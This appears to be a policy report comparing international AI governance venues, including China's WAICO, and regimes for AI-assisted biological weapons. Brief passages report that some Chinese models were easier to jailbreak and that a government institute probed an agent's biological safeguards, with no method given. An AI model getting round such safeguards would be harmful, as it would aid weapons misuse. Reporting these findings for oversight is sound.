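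The network of government AI institutes does more technical work. The United States was one of its ten founding members in 2024, which suggests that the US government objects to joint rules more than to joint measurement. The network's members can compare test methods, but they generally depend on developers for access to models, and the network cannot stop a model's release.

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could provide some of the information sharing that the UN left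 out of the Dialogue's mandate.

The White House has its own set of voluntary commitments from developers, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what standards will apply. They also hire their own auditors, so they could choose lenient ones.

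| Venue | Who takes part | What developers accept | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | 163 countries in 2026 | Nothing | No power to make rules |
| AI summits | A changing group of states and companies | Voluntary promises | States join one declaration and skip the next |
| Network of AI institutes | Ten founding members, without China | Tests by agreement | Cannot stop a release |
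| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate"; incident alerts | No deadlines or common risk limits |
| White House accord | The US government and six companies | Safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary, and one government sets the terms |

The White House accord places heavier demands on frontier developers than anything at the UN, and it covers companies that stayed out of the Paris Call. But other governments have no say in it, although they would share the consequences if an audit missed a serious danger. They could ask to see the audit results, or to have their own institutes repeat some of the tests. That would give them some oversight without a new organisation, but only as long as Washington and the companies agreed.

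The United States and China have also made a narrow deal on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation lists among the main developments of September 2026. The two governments whose participation matters most can evidently cooperate on a specific danger, and so far they have done so without delegating the work to an international body.

### The four questions

1. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue has authority over the developer of a general-purpose model. The panel can describe what a developer's systems did, but cannot demand information. The Paris Call and the White House accord apply to developers that chose to sign.

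2. The United States and China are both UN members. China supports the two bodies, while the United States voted against appointing the panel and considers both an overreach. Neither country signed the Paris Call.

3. The panel and the Dialogue cannot bind states or check compliance. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions. The White House accord provides for outside auditors, whom the companies hire themselves.

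4. The UN took 33 months to go from setting up its advisory body to receiving the panel's preliminary report, and it has produced no rule on AI for companies or states to follow. The 2027 Dialogue is meant to produce common understandings on priorities, which would still not be rules. Guterres's deadline for a framework falls in November 2027.

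## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Nine days after the UN's first dialogue on AI closed in Geneva, China and 28 other states signed a treaty in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which deals only with AI. WAICO already has a host city, a voting rule and a list of members. The proposed AI agencies based on the nuclear model have none of these. But WAICO's treaty does not provide for inspecting developers, and the United States has not joined.

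### From proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at an annual AI conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Chinese officials called it a "useful supplement" to the UN and said the UN would remain the "main channel" for AI governance, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. No country had formally announced its membership before the signing on 16 July 2026, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun counted 38 founding members.

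The treaty was signed less than a year after it was proposed, which is very quick for a treaty, though it requires little of its members. Even so, many governments came to Shanghai and did not sign. The conference that opened the day after the signing drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

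On 6 November China's legislature approved the agreement, making China the first member to ratify it. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

### What the agreement sets up

According to the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras's (2026) article-by-article analysis, the agreement gives WAICO four purposes: to make human-centred AI available to everyone, to create fair conditions for developing it, to narrow the gap in access between countries, and to address AI's risks together. It covers only civilian AI. WAICO is supposed to match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, help countries build skills, encourage open-source development, and "align and coordinate" national strategies, rules and technical standards. The listed functions do not include inspecting developers, licensing models or collecting incident reports.

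| Subject | What the agreement provides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Organs | A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out | The powers of the Council's chair |
| Voting | Two-thirds of members must attend; they seek consensus, then vote by two-thirds of those present and voting | The detailed rules of procedure |
| Budget | Members pay according to their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail; others may donate | How much each member will pay |
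| Joining and leaving | Any state may apply, subject to the Council's approval; leaving takes a year's notice | On what grounds the Council might refuse an applicant |
| Entry into force | Three ratifications | When the other signatories will ratify |

The voting rule gives China no veto. In the weapons talks in Geneva, by contrast, one government can block any decision. If all 38 founding members ratified and attended, a contested decision would need 26 votes, and China would need 12 allies to block it. But China is the host and probably the main source of the technology that other members want, so few of them may be willing to outvote it.

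The low threshold for ratification could matter more than the voting rule. With only three members, any two could adopt the financial rules that later members would inherit. Magliveras warns that WAICO's future would be in doubt if membership did not then grow substantially.

Companies and individuals may give money if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. Suppose a Chinese developer offered to pay for training civil servants in ten African countries, using its own models. The training might be very useful, but it would also win customers for the developer. The Council would have to decide whether the gift distorted WAICO's purposes.

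Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce legally binding principles without a further treaty. That seems unlikely, because the organisation's job is to align and coordinate, and governments that joined for training and technology might not accept binding principles.

### Who joined and who stayed out

SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists 37 WAICO members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. China later counted 38.

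| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (SESEC includes Russia here) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
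| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

No member of the G7 or the EU is on the list. Japan and South Korea are missing, as expected of American allies, but so are India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. These three have large AI ambitions and often work with both the United States and China. Their absence suggests that WAICO has not yet persuaded countries to join if they can get advanced AI elsewhere.

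SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 states account for nearly half the world's territory and population. Their share of the population is closer to two-fifths, and more than 40% of those people live in China. SESEC also notes that most members have limited technological capabilities. WAICO therefore represents many users of AI but, apart from those in China, few developers of frontier models.

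Magliveras argues that the EU will never be interested in the organization because it already has its own AI law. But that law did not stop the EU from signing the Council of Europe's AI convention, so the explanation is incomplete. Disagreement over human rights and Chinese leadership probably matters more.

### How one study placed it among fifteen bodies

In June 2026, a month before the signing, Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published their comparison of WAICO with fourteen other institutions and agreements. They recorded how each one admits members, for example by shared values, by region or without conditions. They scored how formal it was out of five, with a point for each of these that it had: a defined membership, voting rules, a budget, a secretariat and a public charter. Finally, they scored how strongly its founding text emphasised certain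 principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of these scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the EU's AI Act −2 and the UN's panel and dialogue 0. Only WAICO and China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative combined membership open to every state with a clear lean towards sovereignty and development. The initiative is a declaration, so WAICO would be the first organisation with this combination, according to the study.

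The index is biased towards that result because it adds three principles on the development side and subtracts only two on the other. A balanced text that emphasised all five as strongly as possible would score +1, the same as UNESCO's recommendation. Averaging each side before subtracting would correct this. On the new scale, from −1 to 1, the AI Act would score −1 and WAICO between 0.5 and 0.67, depending on its five underlying scores. WAICO would still lean towards development, but less strongly than the AI Act leans the other way.

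WAICO's position is also less isolated than it sounds. UNESCO's recommendation is open to every state, received the top score for its emphasis on development, and scored only half a point below the 2023 initiative on the orientation index. The study did not code the ITU, which has nearly every country as a member and works to widen access to technology. Guey and colleagues reply that the ITU is a technical agency and would fall near the middle, which is plausible, but coding it would have been a better answer.

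The study had only a proposal from which to score WAICO, but it had negotiated legal texts for several of the others. It gave WAICO one point out of five for formality. The signed agreement provides a charter, voting rules and a defined membership, so WAICO would now score at least three. The study also gave WAICO the maximum score for breadth because any state could join, but its 38 founding members are about a fifth of the world's states.

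Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, set no political conditions for joining, and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, whose founders stressed democratic values. All three predictions have held so far. Of the 37 listed states, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the partnership. The prediction about political conditions is the least secure, because the Council could still apply them informally when it considers applicants.

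### A rival organisation or a wider door

Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO partly through "competitive regime creation", political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane's term for when dissatisfied states found a new institution to challenge the rules of existing ones. This is a harder kind of forum shopping, because it requires funding the new forum and persuading others to join.

China has set up a rival to an existing international institution before. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016, gave China a larger say than it had at the World Bank. Britain, France and Germany joined as founding members despite American objections, and the new bank later financed projects jointly with the World Bank. A rival institution can therefore end up working with the one it challenged. But the bank offered its members contracts and a say in its lending, whereas WAICO offers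 rich countries little that they lack.

The term fits WAICO's relationship with the Western clubs better than its relationship with the UN. WAICO's functions include promoting convergence with the UN's work on AI, and China supports the UN panel and dialogue. Guey and colleagues consider three possible roles for WAICO: a competitor to the clubs, a complement to the UN, or a place for developing countries to coordinate. They think the last, which they call a "caucus with an address", fits best.

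Supporters see WAICO as a way to include countries left out of groups such as the G7 and the OECD. Laos, Lesotho and Togo belong to neither. None of the eight Western-led bodies and agreements in the study made development a central aim, while six of the other seven did. A commentary in Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, argues that AI governance is already badly fragmented and gives developing countries far too little representation. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, also expresses hope for rules that consider countries still building their digital capacity.

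UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and welcomed WAICO as a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His endorsement was valuable to China, but most nations are outside WAICO, so it does not itself give every nation a seat.

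Critics expect WAICO to become a second centre of AI governance and worsen fragmentation. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Central European think tank CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO could make China's state-centred approach seem normal by training officials and setting standards. WAICO's members could then promote that approach in more influential forums. Caster calls Serbia's membership a wake-up call for Europe, but says China's bid for leadership has so far been more aspirational than effective.

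A Chinese research institute also sees a split between a multilateral path centred on WAICO and an American one based on export controls and exclusive groups, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*.

Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO seems mostly to bring together projects that China already runs with individual countries, and that it may be a mistake to start by treating it as a rule-making body. President Xi Jinping has announced training for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions and a weather warning system that uses AI. Chinese standards might then spread through the technology itself, since many Chinese developers let anyone download their models' weights, and poorer countries value the low cost.

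Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. If WAICO encouraged stricter testing, it could make models safer in many countries that Western institutions do not serve, but if it only helped these models spread faster, more people would use models with weak safeguards.

Both readings can be right, because a country can gain a seat in an organisation that also divides the world's AI rules. The effect depends largely on whether WAICO's standards are compatible with those of other bodies. Kenya belongs both to WAICO and to the network of government AI institutes, which China has not joined. If the two groups adopted similar tests, Kenyan officials could check Chinese and American models in the same way. If the tests conflicted, a Kenyan company might have to pay for both to sell its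 product in China and the European Union.

### A dedicated body that centralises little

WAICO meets the definition of a dedicated AI body, but it has centralized very little of AI governance. Governments added it to a system that already had more than a hundred institutions. American developers are still governed by American law and their own voluntary promises, the EU still applies its AI Act, and the UN still runs its panel and dialogue.

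Suppose WAICO recommended that developers test whether their models can help people make biological weapons before publishing the weights. China could require its own companies to do this, which would matter because so many people download their models. But those companies would complain that American and French competitors could release models sooner, and China would have a reason to keep the tests easy. The same recommendation from a body that included the United States and the EU would not put Chinese companies at that disadvantage.

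WAICO could still centralise some work among its members. A single training programme could replace dozens of separate agreements with China, and small governments could ask for help together. However, controlling the risks of frontier AI depends much more on whether the leading powers are members of an organisation than on whether it deals only with AI.

SESEC reports that the Council can grant observer status to any non-member state. If the Council admitted them, European governments could attend meetings and compare test methods without endorsing WAICO's principles.

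### The four questions

1. WAICO's mandate gives it no authority over developers of general-purpose models. It can coordinate its members' rules, so it could affect Chinese developers if China chose to apply what the members agreed.

2. China is a founding member. The United States has not joined.

3. The Council can take decisions by a two-thirds vote, but it is unclear whether any of them could bind members on AI, and the agreement provides for no inspections. By early November only China had ratified it.

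4. WAICO took just under a year to go from proposal to signed treaty. Sixteen months after the proposal, it has produced no rule on AI.

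## AI-assisted biological weapons across several regimes

WAICO covers only civilian AI, and governments also kept military AI out of the UN's panel and dialogue. If someone used AI to help make a biological weapon, the main relevant international law would be the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. But the treaty's staff have no access to AI models, and the people who test those models have no access to the laboratories where someone would have to make the weapon.

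### How much AI could help

Biological weapons have always required considerable skill. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks failed. An AI model could supply some of the expertise such a group lacks, for example by explaining unfamiliar research or pointing out mistakes. It could also help skilled biologists do more. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practice.

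The evidence on how much AI helps people make biological weapons is mixed. The second International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It also says that nobody knows how much practical obstacles still hold people back. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 novices safe laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 who could use AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

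That is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but the trial had so few successes in either group that it could easily have missed a modest effect, and models have improved considerably since. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, found only incremental progress in biological AI tools in spring 2026, but said that AI coding agents were lowering the barriers to computational biology.

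### Who can examine the model and who can examine the material

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing or keeping biological agents that have no peaceful justification, and it contains no list of forbidden pathogens. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) argues that the ban therefore covers AI-designed pathogens, because it depends on purpose and not on technology. But a company's release of a general-purpose AI model without safeguards would be hard to treat as a violation, because the company does not intend to make a weapon and the model is not a biological agent. Governments must stop people on their territory from making biological weapons, but the Convention does not require them to test AI models.

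The Convention also has very little capacity. Rhodes and Kemp counted three people in its support unit, and governments have since agreed to add one. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had about 500 staff, an annual budget of roughly €70 million and its own inspectors. Talks on a verification system for biological weapons collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The Convention's lack of inspectors has mattered before. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining.

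WHO publishes guidance on laboratory safety and security, but governments may ignore it. WHO inspects only the two laboratories that hold the smallpox virus, one in the United States and one in Russia.

The Australia Group, which has 42 member countries and the EU, agrees on lists of pathogens and equipment that need an export licence. Its members tell each other when they refuse a licence. The United States belongs, but China and Russia do not. The group's controls exempt information in the public domain, which may include model weights that a developer has published.

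Companies that make DNA to order are in a better position to notice something wrong. Many of the largest have voluntarily checked orders and customers since 2009, but a buyer can look for a company that does not. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft's AI division asked Congress in 2026 to close this gap by regulating the sellers, as Hart reported for The Verge. Microsoft researchers reported in Science in October 2025 that AI-designed proteins could also get past some screening software. They had warned the software's makers first, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. AI specialists and DNA companies can evidently cooperate well, but here they did so because one team of researchers took the initiative.

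AI developers can monitor how customers use the models they host. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. Developers cannot monitor or block use once people download a model's weights and run it on their own computers. Government AI institutes can test models before release, usually by agreement with the developer.

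| Body | Access to the model | Access to the material | Who receives its information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | None; governments report on their own laboratories | Other parties |
| WHO | None | Two smallpox laboratories | Its member states |
| Australia Group | None | Export licences, through its members | Other members |
| DNA companies | None | Their own orders | Police, mostly at the company's discretion |
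| AI developers | Full access to their own models | None | Governments and the public, mostly at the company's discretion |
| AI institutes | By agreement with developers | None | Their own government and the developer |

None of these bodies has access to both the model and the material, so each would detect threats better if they shared information. Suppose that out of a million people who use AI for biology, AI developers flag 2,000 as suspicious and DNA companies flag 1,000, with the same ten dangerous people on both lists. Investigators with only the developers' list would have to check 200 people for every dangerous one. If innocent people landed on each list by chance, about two of them would be on both (1,990 × 990 ÷ 1,000,000). Investigators with both lists could then focus on the roughly 12 people who appear on both, ten of them dangerous.

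Real lists would overlap more, because a vaccine researcher who asks a chatbot about a dangerous virus may also order some of its DNA. But even if 150 such researchers were on both lists, investigators would need to check only 16 people for every dangerous one. No international body is responsible for comparing the lists, and privacy law and commercial secrecy would make it difficult.

### Attempts to strengthen the Convention

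In 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, and urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. The October version of the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) places few demands on governments over new technology. It encourages voluntary codes of conduct and forecasting, and would have the Convention's support unit collect experts' views "within existing mandates and available resources".

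The most useful proposal for AI is a permanent mechanism for scientific advice to the Biological Weapons Convention. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, tested the idea with 38 experts from 32 countries, using AI as the subject. The participants wanted a continuous review of AI trends, according to the network's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*. In *Panelists' Recommendations* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Cassidy Nelson urges governments to make AI and the life sciences the mechanism's first topic. Nelson notes that developers update AI models within weeks, while diplomatic cycles take years.

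The working group, which decides by consensus, missed its target. Its December 2025 session ended with the group on page 21 of a 29-page draft, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025). The parties' annual meetings have been little more than formalities since 2022 because Russia objects to how observers take part.

Negotiators made much more progress in 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by late August they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text. Scientific advisers would report every year and could form temporary groups on particular topics. But negotiators still disagreed over verification and export restrictions, and no government has to honour its agreement to individual paragraphs unless the whole report passes. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and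 the United States alone opposed a compromise on regional and gender balance in choosing experts.

The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. Guterres urged delegates to agree that week, warning that technology was "outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Any agreed report would go to a review conference in 2027. The group's chair has warned that without an agreed report, some measures might have to wait for the next review conference, in 2032.

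The United States has also proposed using AI to enforce the Convention. President Trump made a surprise announcement of an "AI verification system" at the UN in September 2025 (Fluegel 2025, Carnegie Endowment). The US government later invited other countries to join, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. AI might well help analysts search trade records and scientific papers for signs of a hidden programme. But somebody would still have to visit the suspect laboratory, and the Convention gives no inspector the right to do so. In August 2026 the American delegation was questioning the term "legally-binding" in the working group's text on verification.

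### Joint testing by AI institutes

The British and American AI institutes have done more to examine the models themselves. In late 2024 they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, partly for biological abilities. In 2025 the British institute looked for ways around the biological safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI says it received more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

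The wider network of institutes has also run joint exercises, but the published ones focused on subjects other than biology, such as languages, fraud and cybersecurity. This may be partly deliberate, since a detailed account of what a model can do in biology could help an attacker. No agreement requires the institutes to send even a confidential summary to the Convention's support unit.

### Amodei's narrow agreement

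At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Dario Amodei asked governments to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he wanted agreements every country could support. He also proposed a system for notifying governments of serious AI incidents.

The Convention already forbids its 190 parties to make biological weapons by any method, so a ban that only mentioned AI would add very little. It could add a lot if it required governments to make developers test their models, maintain safeguards and report attempted misuse. These duties would be harder to negotiate because companies would have to spend money and time on them. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic already tests every model for dangerous biological abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario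 Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). Common rules would therefore probably burden some of its competitors more, especially those that publish their model weights.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which distributes such models, warned the same meeting against concentrating powerful AI in a few companies and countries. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, takes nearly the opposite view in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), calling for only trusted researchers to have access to the most capable biological AI. He says Russia, China and North Korea are still developing biological weapons, which Russia and China deny. If he is right, there would be little reason to trust a new promise from those governments, and giving them detailed test results could be dangerous. They would still have reason to cooperate against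 terrorists, who could attack them too.

Governments could adopt a narrow agreement at the Biological Weapons Convention's 2027 review conference without creating a new global institution for AI, which the United States opposes. The agreement would also fit President Trump's promise to enforce the Convention, so it may be the most realistic form of Amodei's idea.

### Three possible remedies

Without merging the two regimes into one institution, governments could give the biological regime a mandate on AI, give an AI body a mandate on biology, or have the two exchange information through permanent liaison staff.

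Giving the biological regime an AI mandate would cost governments fairly little, though the sum would be large for the Convention. The OPCW's budget is about €140,000 per employee, so ten specialists would cost the Convention about €1.4 million a year, and probably more given what AI companies pay. The EU, one of the Convention's main donors, has given it just over €14 million since 2006, according to UNODA's *European Union support to the Biological Weapons Convention*. The OPCW's scientific advisers already have a working group on AI, which held its third meeting in September 2025 (OPCW, 2025). A similar group for biology would understand the material well, but it would have no right to test a model. Delegates had also not settled how far the new bodies would need consensus, so one government might be able to block an unwelcome finding.

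An AI body with a biological mandate could address the danger before a model is released. It would need virologists, secure premises and a set of test questions too sensitive to share with most of its own members. No existing body is well suited to this. The network of AI institutes excludes China, WAICO does not include the United States, and the UN's panel cannot demand access to models. An AI body with this mandate could also miss specialised biological tools, which small university groups can build with far less computing power than a frontier model needs. It would learn nothing about a weapons programme that did not use AI.

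A liaison arrangement would cost the least. Two people on each side would cost about €560,000 a year at the OPCW's average cost per person, and no government would need to ratify anything. Informal contacts already exist. In February 2026, the Convention's support unit worked with UNIDIR on a briefing about frontier AI (UNIDIR, *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence*, 2026). In June 2025, the OPCW's AI group met at a BRICS centre for AI in Shanghai (OPCW, 2025), with help from the Chinese academy that leads work on ITU's AI benchmark.

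But liaison staff could pass on only what each side already knows. The Convention has no inspection results to share, and the institutes may have promised developers confidentiality. A warning would also be useless if nobody had to act on it. Liaison is still the best place to start, because it is cheap and could begin before the 2027 review conference. The larger weakness is that checking for misuse is voluntary for many DNA companies and AI developers. National laws could require checks without any of the three remedies, although a buyer could still go to a country without such laws.

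### The four questions

1. The Convention gives no one authority over the developer of a general-purpose model. It obliges governments to prevent biological weapons on their territory, and they could use that duty to justify regulating developers. AI institutes usually test models by agreement.

2. The United States and China are both parties to the Convention. China belongs to neither the Australia Group nor the network of AI institutes.

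3. The Convention binds its parties but has no system for verifying compliance. A government can complain to the Security Council, where a veto can block any action. The Australia Group's lists and WHO's laboratory guidance are not binding.

4. The Convention's general ban has applied since 1975 and needs no amendment to cover weapons made with AI. The parties have no rule specifically on AI. Their working group first met in March 2023 and began its last scheduled session 45 months later without an agreed report.

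## Proposals for one institution covering AI, biological and nuclear catastrophe

Some scholars would put several kinds of catastrophe under one treaty or organisation. This would go much further than liaison between AI and biological specialists, which would leave two regimes with separate members and budgets. Governments have never created such an institution. The proposals range from a regulator that could ban a technology worldwide to a panel that would only publish reports, and few would give one body control over AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons.

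### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan on 14 June. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech.

Under the plan, an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activities and could license and inspect the rest, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Violators would face automatic punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would destroy its own bombs once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build one.

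Baruch said that a country giving up its best weapons needed a guarantee of safety against biological weapons and gas too, and, "why not?", against war itself. But the authority he proposed would have dealt only with atomic energy, so the plan is a precursor of the all-hazards idea mainly in its ambition. The commission approved the plan on 31 December 1946, but it went no further because the Soviet Union, which wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, opposed it in the Security Council.

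### A regulator for three technologies

The most detailed modern proposal is Wilson's 2013 paper, *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*. It proposes one treaty for AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology (building materials and machines at close to the scale of molecules), but leaves out nuclear weapons. Wilson thought that only bioengineering already posed a catastrophic risk, but argued for a common treaty because the three fields would increasingly overlap, for example if an AI system designed new organisms, and because countries could add later technologies without starting negotiations again.

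A body of scientists, lawyers, officials and civil society representatives would run the system. It would resemble the US Environmental Protection Agency but have authority in every member state. It could require permits, set safety rules for laboratories or ban a technology altogether. It would act when it saw "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk was unacceptable, and developers would then have to prove that the risk was acceptable. If nobody could estimate the probability of a disaster, it could still demand affordable precautions against the worst case, such as a failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controlled weapons.

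Under Wilson's proposal, laboratories doing sufficiently dangerous research would register internationally, announce certain experiments in advance and open their records to inspectors. Experts could require scientists to remove dangerous details from their publications. Wilson was writing soon after researchers made bird flu spread between ferrets, which started a long argument over whether to publish the method. Citizens could challenge a project before a specialised "science court", whose judges would have to consider minority scientific opinions.

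Most of these measures suit biology better than AI, because inspectors can visit the laboratories where dangerous viruses have to be kept, whereas thousands of people can modify a published AI model at home.

Wilson's method for adding technologies also has a legal weakness. Experts would draft a change, and a majority or two-thirds vote of the member states would make it binding on all. Wilson cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent because its parties can tighten limits on ozone-depleting chemicals by a two-thirds vote. But that procedure covers only chemicals already in the treaty. To add HFCs, the parties needed the Kigali Amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Letting other governments bring a new technology under international control would be a far larger concession, and the leading AI states would have the most to lose from it.

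### Where to negotiate such a treaty

*How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (Wilson and Baum, 2013) considers which forum could produce such a treaty and finds problems with all the existing ones.

| Forum | Advantage | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | The most common source of global treaties | Only states and certain UN bodies can put a subject on its agenda |
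| UN Economic and Social Council | More than 3,500 non-governmental organisations have consultative status | Only states can propose treaty text, and it has less weight than the Assembly |
| WHO | Already worked on genetic engineering and nanotechnology | AI falls outside its public health mandate, and money was short |
| UNESCO | Has a commission on the ethics of technology | Usually prefers non-binding texts |
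| OECD | Scientific and economic expertise | Had only 34 members, all developed countries |
| UN Environment Programme | Experience in starting treaties | AI and engineered viruses seem to fall outside its mandate |

Wilson and Baum therefore leaned towards a new body that would begin by studying emerging technologies and later draft a treaty. They cited the International Union for Conservation of Nature, a network of governments and campaigners that drafted the convention on trade in endangered species. Governments could join such a body before agreeing to any restrictions. Governments could also leave it at the first stage indefinitely, as they have done with the Internet Governance Forum.

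The obstacles have changed little since 2013. UNESCO did take up AI, but it issued a recommendation rather than a treaty, as its record suggested it would. WHO has adopted a second treaty, on pandemics, but has lost its largest contributor. Wilson and Baum also warned of "treaty fatigue", because poor countries lack the staff to administer more agreements and rich countries do not want to pay for them.

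### An office, a framework treaty and a panel

Later proposals would give an all-hazards institution much less power. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report funded by Finland's foreign ministry, suggests a UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction. Existential risks, the extreme end of global catastrophic risk, threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The office would connect researchers with UN agencies, keep problems from being overlooked because no agency is responsible for them, and warn of unexpected dangers. It could start as a small team in the UN's disaster risk or humanitarian office and become independent later.

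The report warns that a weak office could do harm, because other agencies might assume that someone else was handling the problem. Beyond the office, two of the report's three main recommendations each address a single hazard: rules for research on cooling the planet artificially, and international exercises to prepare for engineered pandemics.

*Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021) is mainly about Britain's own resilience, but it also recommends a global treaty on risks to the future of humanity, modelled on nuclear and climate agreements, according to Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer*. Axios thought such a treaty could at least raise the profile of these risks. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, by Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, describes a route to such a treaty in which Britain would first set up light arrangements with countries such as Australia, Japan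 and New Zealand. A formal treaty might follow, backed by Security Council resolutions.

The first step looks achievable, partly because those three countries have no nuclear weapons and do not lead in frontier AI. The last step would need the consent of the United States, Russia and China, and starting with friendly governments delays negotiations with them without making those negotiations easier.

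A proposed Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks would be limited to assessing risks and, unlike the UN's AI panel, recommending policies. The UN General Assembly would create it, and volunteer experts would review published research on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and other dangers, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for global warming. One working group would assess particular hazards, and another would study questions common to all of them, such as how to forecast rare events.

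Governments would have to approve each topic, and later each line of the summary for policymakers, by 90% of the votes cast. If all 193 UN members voted, 20 could block a line. This rule is better than giving every government a veto, but nuclear-armed states and their allies could easily find 20 votes against an unwelcome sentence about their arsenals. Drafting would take about a year and review several more months, which is slow for AI. Independent authors don't need governments' approval. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers climate, weapons of mass destruction, military AI and asteroids in one volume, but no government has to respond to it.

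### What Rhodes and Kemp's map shows

Rhodes and Kemp did the broadest survey of the existing rules in 2019. They mapped governance for eight categories of risk: AI; asteroids; pandemics and biological and chemical warfare; climate change; solar geoengineering; nuclear war; super-volcanic eruptions; and risks nobody has identified yet. They found that no central body had the power to anticipate global catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them.

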